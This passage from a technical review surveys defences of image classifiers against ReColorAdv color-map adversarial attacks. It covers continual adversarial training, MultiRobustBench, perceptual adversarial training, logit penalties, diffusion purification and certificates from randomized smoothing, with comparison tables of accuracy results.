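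The experiments show the same limitation. When the developer fine-tuned with the penalty on color maps alone, accuracy under L-infinity changes fell from 42.1% to 27.4%, a slightly larger drop than without the penalty. The penalty had worked much better one round earlier, when the developer fine-tuned on L-infinity changes. In that round, accuracy under StAdv fell from 61.5% to 47.3% with the penalty and from 54.5% to 11.2% without it. Replay fixes the problem with color maps because it applies the training loss and the penalty to every known attack in turn.

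The next table compares the networks after all four attacks. "Average" is the mean accuracy under these attacks, and the total hours include the initial training. Training from scratch has no separate color round, so both time columns give its full training time.

| Method | Clean | Average | Union | Hours for color round | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 3.1 | 16.1 |
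| Newest attack only, penalty | 90.5% | 46.0% | 19.2% | 4.2 | 27.9 |
| Replay | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Replay, penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Worst case of known attacks | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| From scratch, random | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| From scratch, average | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| From scratch, worst case | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 | 61.1 |

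Replay with the penalty came within 2.5 points of the best union accuracy in less than half the time, and kept 72.4% accuracy under ReColorAdv. The network already had 72.2% accuracy under ReColorAdv before it was fine-tuned on color maps, partly because the penalty helps against color maps the network has never seen. Union accuracy fell from 35.5% to 34.9% during the color round.

Fine-tuning on the worst case of all known attacks, without any penalty, reached 36.0% union accuracy in almost exactly the same total time. The one-point difference between the two methods is too small to rank them. The penalty's advantages are four points more clean accuracy and a color round that took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. Both would matter to a developer who needs to patch a deployed classifier quickly.

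These results may not hold for other data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Dai and colleagues found that training from scratch worked better than fine-tuning. They also found that the first attack used affects how robust the final network is, but they leave open how to choose it.

A later defence gives each attack its own part of the network. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) starts from CLIP, a large pretrained model of images and text, and leaves its weights fixed. It adds small trainable modules, called experts, and a router for each attack that combines them. A separate network selects the router for each image. After training against seven attacks on ImageNet, the classifier kept between 60.7% and 64.1% accuracy under each, about five to eight points more than the best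 earlier method. However, several of the seven are different ways of searching for small pixel changes, and none is a color map. Retaining robustness to two searches within the same threat model is probably easier than retaining it to both StAdv and ReColorAdv.

### MultiRobustBench

Differences in networks, bounds and attack steps make it hard to compare defences across papers. To put them on a common scale, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 existing CIFAR-10 networks on nine kinds of attack, including ReColorAdv and StAdv. They ran each attack at 20 strengths, or 180 settings in total. For each setting $P$, a network $h$ gets the score

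$$100 \times \frac{\text{acc}(h, P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)},$$

where $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that exact attack. A network that keeps 30% accuracy where the specialist keeps 60% scores 50. The benchmark ranks networks by their average score and, separately, by their lowest.

The best average was 67.76, for a network trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity changes with extra training data. (The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes.) The highest worst-case score was only 3.30, for a network trained against an attack with an LPIPS bound, which means it kept about one thirtieth of the specialist's accuracy in its worst setting. Dai and colleagues note that every network did worse than random guessing in its worst case. The worst-case score is a harsh measure because a single setting out of 180 determines it.

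None of the 16 networks had trained on color maps, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well joint training with them works. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The best average score was 38.48 against elastic distortions, which bend the picture, and 50.35 against StAdv. This agrees with the 2020 results, where worst-case training beat average training mainly by improving accuracy under StAdv.

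The scores for ReColorAdv depend on the quality of the specialist. A ResNet-18 from 2022 that was trained against color maps resisted a 10-step attack but did badly against a 100-step one. If the benchmark's specialists have the same weakness, $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is too low for color maps, which inflates every network's ReColorAdv score.

Dai and colleagues also trained four sizes of ResNet on attacks with an LPIPS bound. The two smaller ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally scored higher on the benchmark than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, so a larger network may not do better. The researchers suggest that larger networks overfit to the kinds of attack they train on. Adding a million synthetic training pictures raised a ResNet-18's average score to 69.14, higher than any network on the leaderboard, but hardly changed its lowest score.

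More recent work on multiple attacks doesn't always include color maps. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, reports record union accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only over L1, L2 and L-infinity changes. A high score on that test is weak evidence of accuracy under StAdv. In the 2020 experiments, the network trained on L2 changes kept 39.5% accuracy under L-infinity changes and 47.8% under L2 changes, but only 7.8% under StAdv.

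## Defences that do not train on color maps

A developer who trains on color maps has to know about them in advance and run a slow attack on every training picture. Other defences remove the color, train on a broader set of changes, or penalize networks whose outputs change too easily. Several of these raise accuracy under ReColorAdv to between 60% and 71% on CIFAR-10. Purification, which cleans a picture before classifying it, and mathematical certificates have done well against other attacks. But nobody seems to have tested purification against ReColorAdv or extended the certificates to cover it.

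### Removing color

Laidlaw and Feizi tested the most obvious defence, converting every picture to gray before classifying it. This lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 88.3% and barely changed its accuracy under attack. Accuracy was 4.1% with the conversion and 3.0% without it under the CIELUV attack, and 5.3% with it and 5.9% without it under the RGB attack.

Gray-scale conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a weighted sum. This removes chroma but keeps lightness, and the attacker can still shift the lightness of a middle gray by about 15 steps.

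The attacker also keeps some of the freedom that color provides, because the conversion to gray happens after the attack. With the common weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, a red of (0.80, 0.20, 0.20) and a green of (0.20, 0.51, 0.20) both turn into a gray of 0.38, so no function of gray level alone could separate them. An RGB color map can, by raising every channel of the red by 0.1 and lowering every channel of the green by 0.1. The grays are then 0.48 and 0.28, and a red berry that was invisible against a green leaf in the gray image now stands out.

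### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training on all changes that keep the LPIPS distance $d$ from the original picture small, whatever their kind:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d(\tilde x, x) \le \epsilon} L(\theta, \tilde x, y) \Big].$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) never runs ReColorAdv, but its threat model includes any color map whose output stays within the LPIPS bound.

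The inner maximum needs a fast attack. Their LPA attack repeats its search up to five times, so for training they use a version called Fast-LPA, which searches only once:

1. Add a little random noise to the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss minus $\lambda$ times any excess over the LPIPS bound.
3. Estimate how quickly the LPIPS distance grows in the direction of the gradient, by trying a small step.
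4. Move in that direction by an LPIPS distance of $\eta$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, raising $\lambda$ from about 1 to 10 and lowering $\eta$ from about $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/10$.

Fast-LPA takes large early steps to explore, and a growing penalty then pulls the picture back toward the bound. It doesn't enforce the bound at the end, so some training pictures lie outside it. With 10 steps, it needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for ordinary projected gradient descent. Training attacks only the pictures that the network already classifies correctly, to protect clean accuracy.

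PAT comes in two versions. The self-bounded version uses the activations of the network being trained to compute the LPIPS distance, so the threat model changes as the network learns. The other version uses a fixed AlexNet. The table compares both versions with training on color maps and training on L-infinity changes.

| Data | Training | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
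| CIFAR-10 | Color maps | 93.4% | 65.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 86.8% | 54.5% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT (own) | 82.4% | 71.0% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT (AlexNet) | 71.6% | 67.5% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | Color maps | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | L-infinity | 81.7% | 37.5% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT (own) | 72.6% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% |
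| ImageNet-100 | PAT (AlexNet) | 75.7% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 39.0% | 25.5% |

On CIFAR-10, both versions of PAT beat the network trained on ReColorAdv itself. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect this is because PAT trains on a wider range of changes, and the gain from doubling the bound in color training supports them. But that gain also means PAT had been compared with a weak competitor. With the doubled bound, the color-trained network was ten points better than the best PAT network in the table, both under ReColorAdv and on clean pictures. PAT's advantage is that it also protects against other attacks.

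PAT provides that protection but lowers clean accuracy by 12 to 23 points compared with ordinary training. With the AlexNet version on CIFAR-10, most of the total drop in accuracy comes from this loss, because ReColorAdv lowers accuracy by only another 4.1 points.

The size of the bound matters more than the choice between the two versions. The test attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average LPIPS distance of 1.13 when measured with AlexNet, for which the training bound was 1, and 0.88 when measured with a PAT-trained ResNet-50, for which the bound was only 0.5. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered the AlexNet bound to 0.7, clean accuracy rose to 80.0% and accuracy under ReColorAdv to 71.5%, close to the self-bounded results. The other settings they varied also had little effect on robustness to color maps. Across nine versions of PAT on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ReColorAdv stayed between 66.4% and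 73.4%, while accuracy under StAdv ranged from 10.3% to 64.5%.

Under ReColorAdv on ImageNet-100, PAT fell more than 24 points short of color training. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that, at the bounds they used, ReColorAdv's changes were the most visible of any attack's. Since LPIPS distance tracks visibility, the color changes probably lay further outside PAT's training bound than the other attacks' changes. Against color maps, PAT still beat L-infinity training by 3 to 8 points.

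Laidlaw and colleagues also tested manifold regularization, which other researchers developed and which doesn't use adversarial examples in training. The resulting classifier had 63.1% accuracy under ReColorAdv and a union accuracy of 21.2%, but only 72.1% accuracy on clean images.

### Penalties on logit movement

PAT broadens the set of training attacks, whereas Dai and colleagues trained with a single pixel-norm attack and penalized the largest distance that this attack could move a picture's logits. For a network trained on L2 changes of up to 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 44.9% to 65.5%, about as high as that of the 2020 network trained on color maps. Accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.1% to 48.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%, and training took twice as long.

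Their theorem only partly explains this. It bounds the gap between the loss under L2 changes and the loss under color maps, but the bound includes how far color maps move the logits, which the penalty doesn't measure. Color maps can also change a picture by much more than the L2 limit of 0.5. Lightening a middle-gray CIFAR-10 picture by 15 steps gives an L2 distance of about 3.3. The penalty can help at that distance only if logits that change slowly near a picture also change slowly further away, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

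A cheaper penalty replaces the search with random noise. It measures how far the logits move when the developer adds uniform or normally distributed noise to the picture, so it needs no extra attack. (Dai and colleagues give a scale of 2 for uniform noise and 0.2 for normal noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise between −2 and 2 would drown the picture, so they presumably measure it on a different scale.)

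The next table compares these penalties in a separate experiment. The "Training attack" column gives accuracy under the attack used in training. The elastic attack warps the image.

| Training attack and penalty | Clean | Training attack | ReColorAdv | StAdv | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, none | 91.1% | 70.0% | 33.7% | 0.8% | 45.1% |
| L2, logit movement | 89.6% | 70.3% | 51.0% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
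| L2, uniform noise | 88.3% | 66.7% | 60.2% | 26.2% | 46.8% |
| L2, normal noise | 86.9% | 68.2% | 58.3% | 16.5% | 46.8% |
| L-infinity, none | 85.5% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 51.0% |
| L-infinity, logit movement | 83.2% | 51.5% | 61.0% | 19.5% | 49.8% |
| L-infinity, uniform noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| L-infinity, normal noise | 80.7% | 46.1% | 70.5% | 34.6% | 52.0% |

When combined with L-infinity training, both kinds of noise raised accuracy under ReColorAdv to about 70%, but they lowered accuracy by 5 to 7.5 points on clean pictures and by 5 to 10 points under the L-infinity attack. The penalty that uses a search caused smaller losses but also a smaller improvement under ReColorAdv.

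The noise penalty may work because the noise is large. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, if that is on the 0-to-1 scale, typically moves a pixel value several times as far as the L-infinity bound of 8/255. The network then has to keep its logits steady over the distances that color maps cover, not just within the training bound.

Part of the improvement that Dai and colleagues measured could come from weaker attacks, if they kept the smoothness terms of ReColorAdv and StAdv in their tests. ReColorAdv's smoothness penalty restricts the attack more against networks with small logits. A penalty on logit movement encourages small logits, because halving every logit also halves its movement. StAdv has a similar smoothness term for its flow field.

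The results fit this suspicion. The penalties helped most against ReColorAdv and StAdv, with gains of up to 27 and 36 points. Dai and colleagues also tested the elastic attack and seven others from a separate benchmark, and no penalty raised accuracy against any of these by more than eight points. StAdv and the elastic attack both move pixels, yet uniform noise with L-infinity training raised accuracy by 36 points against StAdv and lowered it by two against the elastic attack.

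This doesn't prove the gains are an artifact, since the attacks also differ in strength and in how they search. Running ReColorAdv with the smoothness penalty scaled to each network's logits would settle the question, preferably with more than the 20 steps Dai and colleagues used.

### Cleaning the picture first

Many other defences try to filter out the attack, either from the picture or from the network's internal activations. Yuan and colleagues tested several color attacks on eleven defended classifiers, using examples made against a different network. ReColorAdv's examples succeeded 22.8% of the time on average, ranging from 5.6% to 38.0%. Their own attack, which has no size bound on colors, succeeded 48.1% of the time. They suggest that the defences that remove noise from the activations failed because color attacks add little of the fine-grained noise these defences target. The ReColorAdv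 figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because an attacker with access to the defended classifier could optimize against it directly.

The best-known current approach uses diffusion models, networks trained to turn random noise into realistic pictures. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the incoming picture, uses a diffusion model to remove it step by step, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise swamps the attacker's small pixel changes, and the diffusion model then fills in plausible detail. The method works without retraining the classifier or knowing the attack. However, the paper acknowledges that DiffPure cannot defend against color-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to color.

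Color maps should be hard for a purifier to remove. Suppose that an attacker makes 300 sky pixels bluer by 0.06 each, and the purifier adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel. In a single pixel, the noise is about four times as large as the shift. Averaged over the patch, however, the noise falls to $0.25/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.014, so the shift is about four times as large as the noise. A slightly bluer sky is also realistic, so a model that restores realistic pictures will tend to keep it, whereas it would smooth out speckle, which looks wrong in a natural sky.

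The closest test, in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), supports this. It used a color-transfer technique to change only the colors of ImageNet pictures. Three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, lost about twice as much accuracy on the recolored pictures as MAEP, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion. No attacker chose these colors to fool the classifier, so ReColorAdv could lower accuracy further.

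Tests against other attacks provide little evidence of robustness to color maps. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), which uses a diffusion model as the classifier, reports accuracies between 87.5% and 93.6% under StAdv, far above those of adversarial training. However, its tests of unseen attacks cover only L-infinity, L2 and StAdv. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) compares its purifier with PAT on the same three attacks and omits ReColorAdv, although the PAT results it reproduces include a ReColorAdv figure. *ADBM* (2024) tests a purifier against the color attack by Yuan and colleagues, but only with an attacker who has no access to the defence.

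One likely reason for the gap is the amount of computation required. To attack DiffPure properly, the ADBM paper computes gradients through the entire purification process and averages them over 20 random runs in each of 200 steps. With the same averaging, ReColorAdv's usual 300 steps would need 6,000 runs per picture, each involving dozens of passes through the diffusion model.

Weaker tests can make a purifier look much more robust than it is. In *PurSAMERE* (2026), a 20-step deterministic attack with small pixel changes left two diffusion purifiers with 16.8% and 5.0% accuracy. The same paper lists 42.2% for DiffPure under a different attack, which averages over the purifier's randomness. A good result for purification against color maps would therefore need checking with several kinds of attack.

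### Vision-language models

Models such as CLIP classify a picture by comparing it with written labels, and they learn from far more varied pictures than CIFAR-10 contains. There seem to be no published tests of these models with ReColorAdv, but results from related attacks give little reason to think that this makes them less sensitive to color.

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) changed the lighting in pictures to fool several versions of CLIP. Accuracy fell by nearly 60% for three of them, and the attack succeeded up to 82% of the time on a fourth. Larger models that answer questions about pictures also gave around 40% fewer correct answers. Lighting can change two patches of the same color differently, which a color map can't do. The results show that a broad training set doesn't protect a model from changes in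 illumination, but they don't measure how well it would withstand a smooth color map with ReColorAdv's bounds.

Hardening CLIP against pixel changes may not help either. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that attacked images produce nearly the same internal representation as the originals did before fine-tuning. This needs no labels and protects other models that use the encoder. But *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models under natural variation, found that robust CLIP did worse than the original CLIP in most cases. These tests varied other things besides color, so they are only indirect evidence about color maps.

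### Certificates for color changes

A better attack could lower any of these accuracy figures, but it couldn't invalidate a certificate, which is a proof of robustness. Certificates exist for simple color changes, and most use randomized smoothing.

Take a change in brightness, which adds the same number $b$ to every pixel value. The defender makes many copies of the incoming picture, adds a different random amount of brightness to each, and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If an attacker has already added $b$, this only shifts the center of the random amounts. When the amounts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning class has probability $p$, the answer can't change as long as

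$$|b| < \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.3$, a guarantee for every $b$ up to 0.4 requires the winning class to win on about 91% of the copies.

The proof works because two brightness changes in a row amount to a single one, whose size is their sum. Researchers call changes with this property resolvable. Contrast factors multiply instead of adding, and so do the exponents in gamma correction, which replaces each value $x$ with $x^\gamma$. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) therefore smooths over the exponent directly, and presents the first classifiers with certificates for gamma correction. *General Lipschitz* (2023) covers brightness, contrast, gamma and some pairs of these with a single method:

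| Change | Certified range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% |
| Contrast | factor of 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% |
| Gamma | exponent of 0.5 to 1, or 1 to 2 | 66% |
| Brightness and contrast | −0.4 to 0.4, and 0.6 to 1.4 | 62% |
| Gamma and contrast | 0.8 to 1.4, and 0.6 to 2.0 | 62% |

These ranges are wide. A brightness change of 0.4 is four times ReColorAdv's RGB bound. Hue shifts are also additive, wrapping around the color wheel, so the same argument should extend to them. The published certificates, however, mostly cover brightness, contrast and gamma.

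But each of these changes has only one or two parameters. A certificate for brightness gives no guarantee against a map that lightens reds and darkens greens. No published certificate seems to cover a smooth three-dimensional color map, and there are at least two obstacles to producing one.

The first is that color maps don't combine by simple addition. Suppose the attacker applies a map with shift $s_f$, and the defender then applies a random map with shift $s_r$. A pixel of color $x$ ends up at

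$$x + s_f(x) + s_r\big(x + s_f(x)\big).$$

The defender's shift depends on the color after the attack, so the result differs from the sum of the two shifts at $x$. In general, the same grid can't represent the combined map. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to changes that aren't resolvable, such as pixelation and most kinds of blur, but its certified accuracy is lower for these than for resolvable changes.

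The second obstacle is the number of values that the attacker can adjust. Even if shifts did add up, the smoothing argument would cover them only up to a certain combined Euclidean length. ReColorAdv's RGB grid has 46,875 numbers, each of which can move by 0.1, so the combined length can reach $0.1\sqrt{46{,}875}$, or about 21.7. Covering that length would take random shifts with a standard deviation of about 7, on a color scale from 0 to 1, even if the winning class had a probability of 99.9%. Only grid points near a picture's own colors matter, but a picture that uses 500 such points would still need a standard deviation of about 1.25, which would make it unrecognizable.

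A certificate for pixel changes doesn't give a useful guarantee against color maps, because the changes they make can be too large. On CIFAR-10, an RGB color map can produce an L2 distance of up to $0.1\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 5.5. The network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on L2 changes kept only 47.8% accuracy at a distance of 1, so its certified accuracy at that distance can't be higher than 47.8%.

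A much coarser grid would be more manageable. With three points along each color coordinate, a map has 81 adjustable numbers and a maximum length of 0.9. The required standard deviation is then about 0.29, close to the 0.3 that *General Lipschitz* uses for brightness. Such a map could still tint the shadows or darken the greens, but the coarser grid would exclude most of the finer maps available to ReColorAdv. A proof would also still have to account for how color maps combine.
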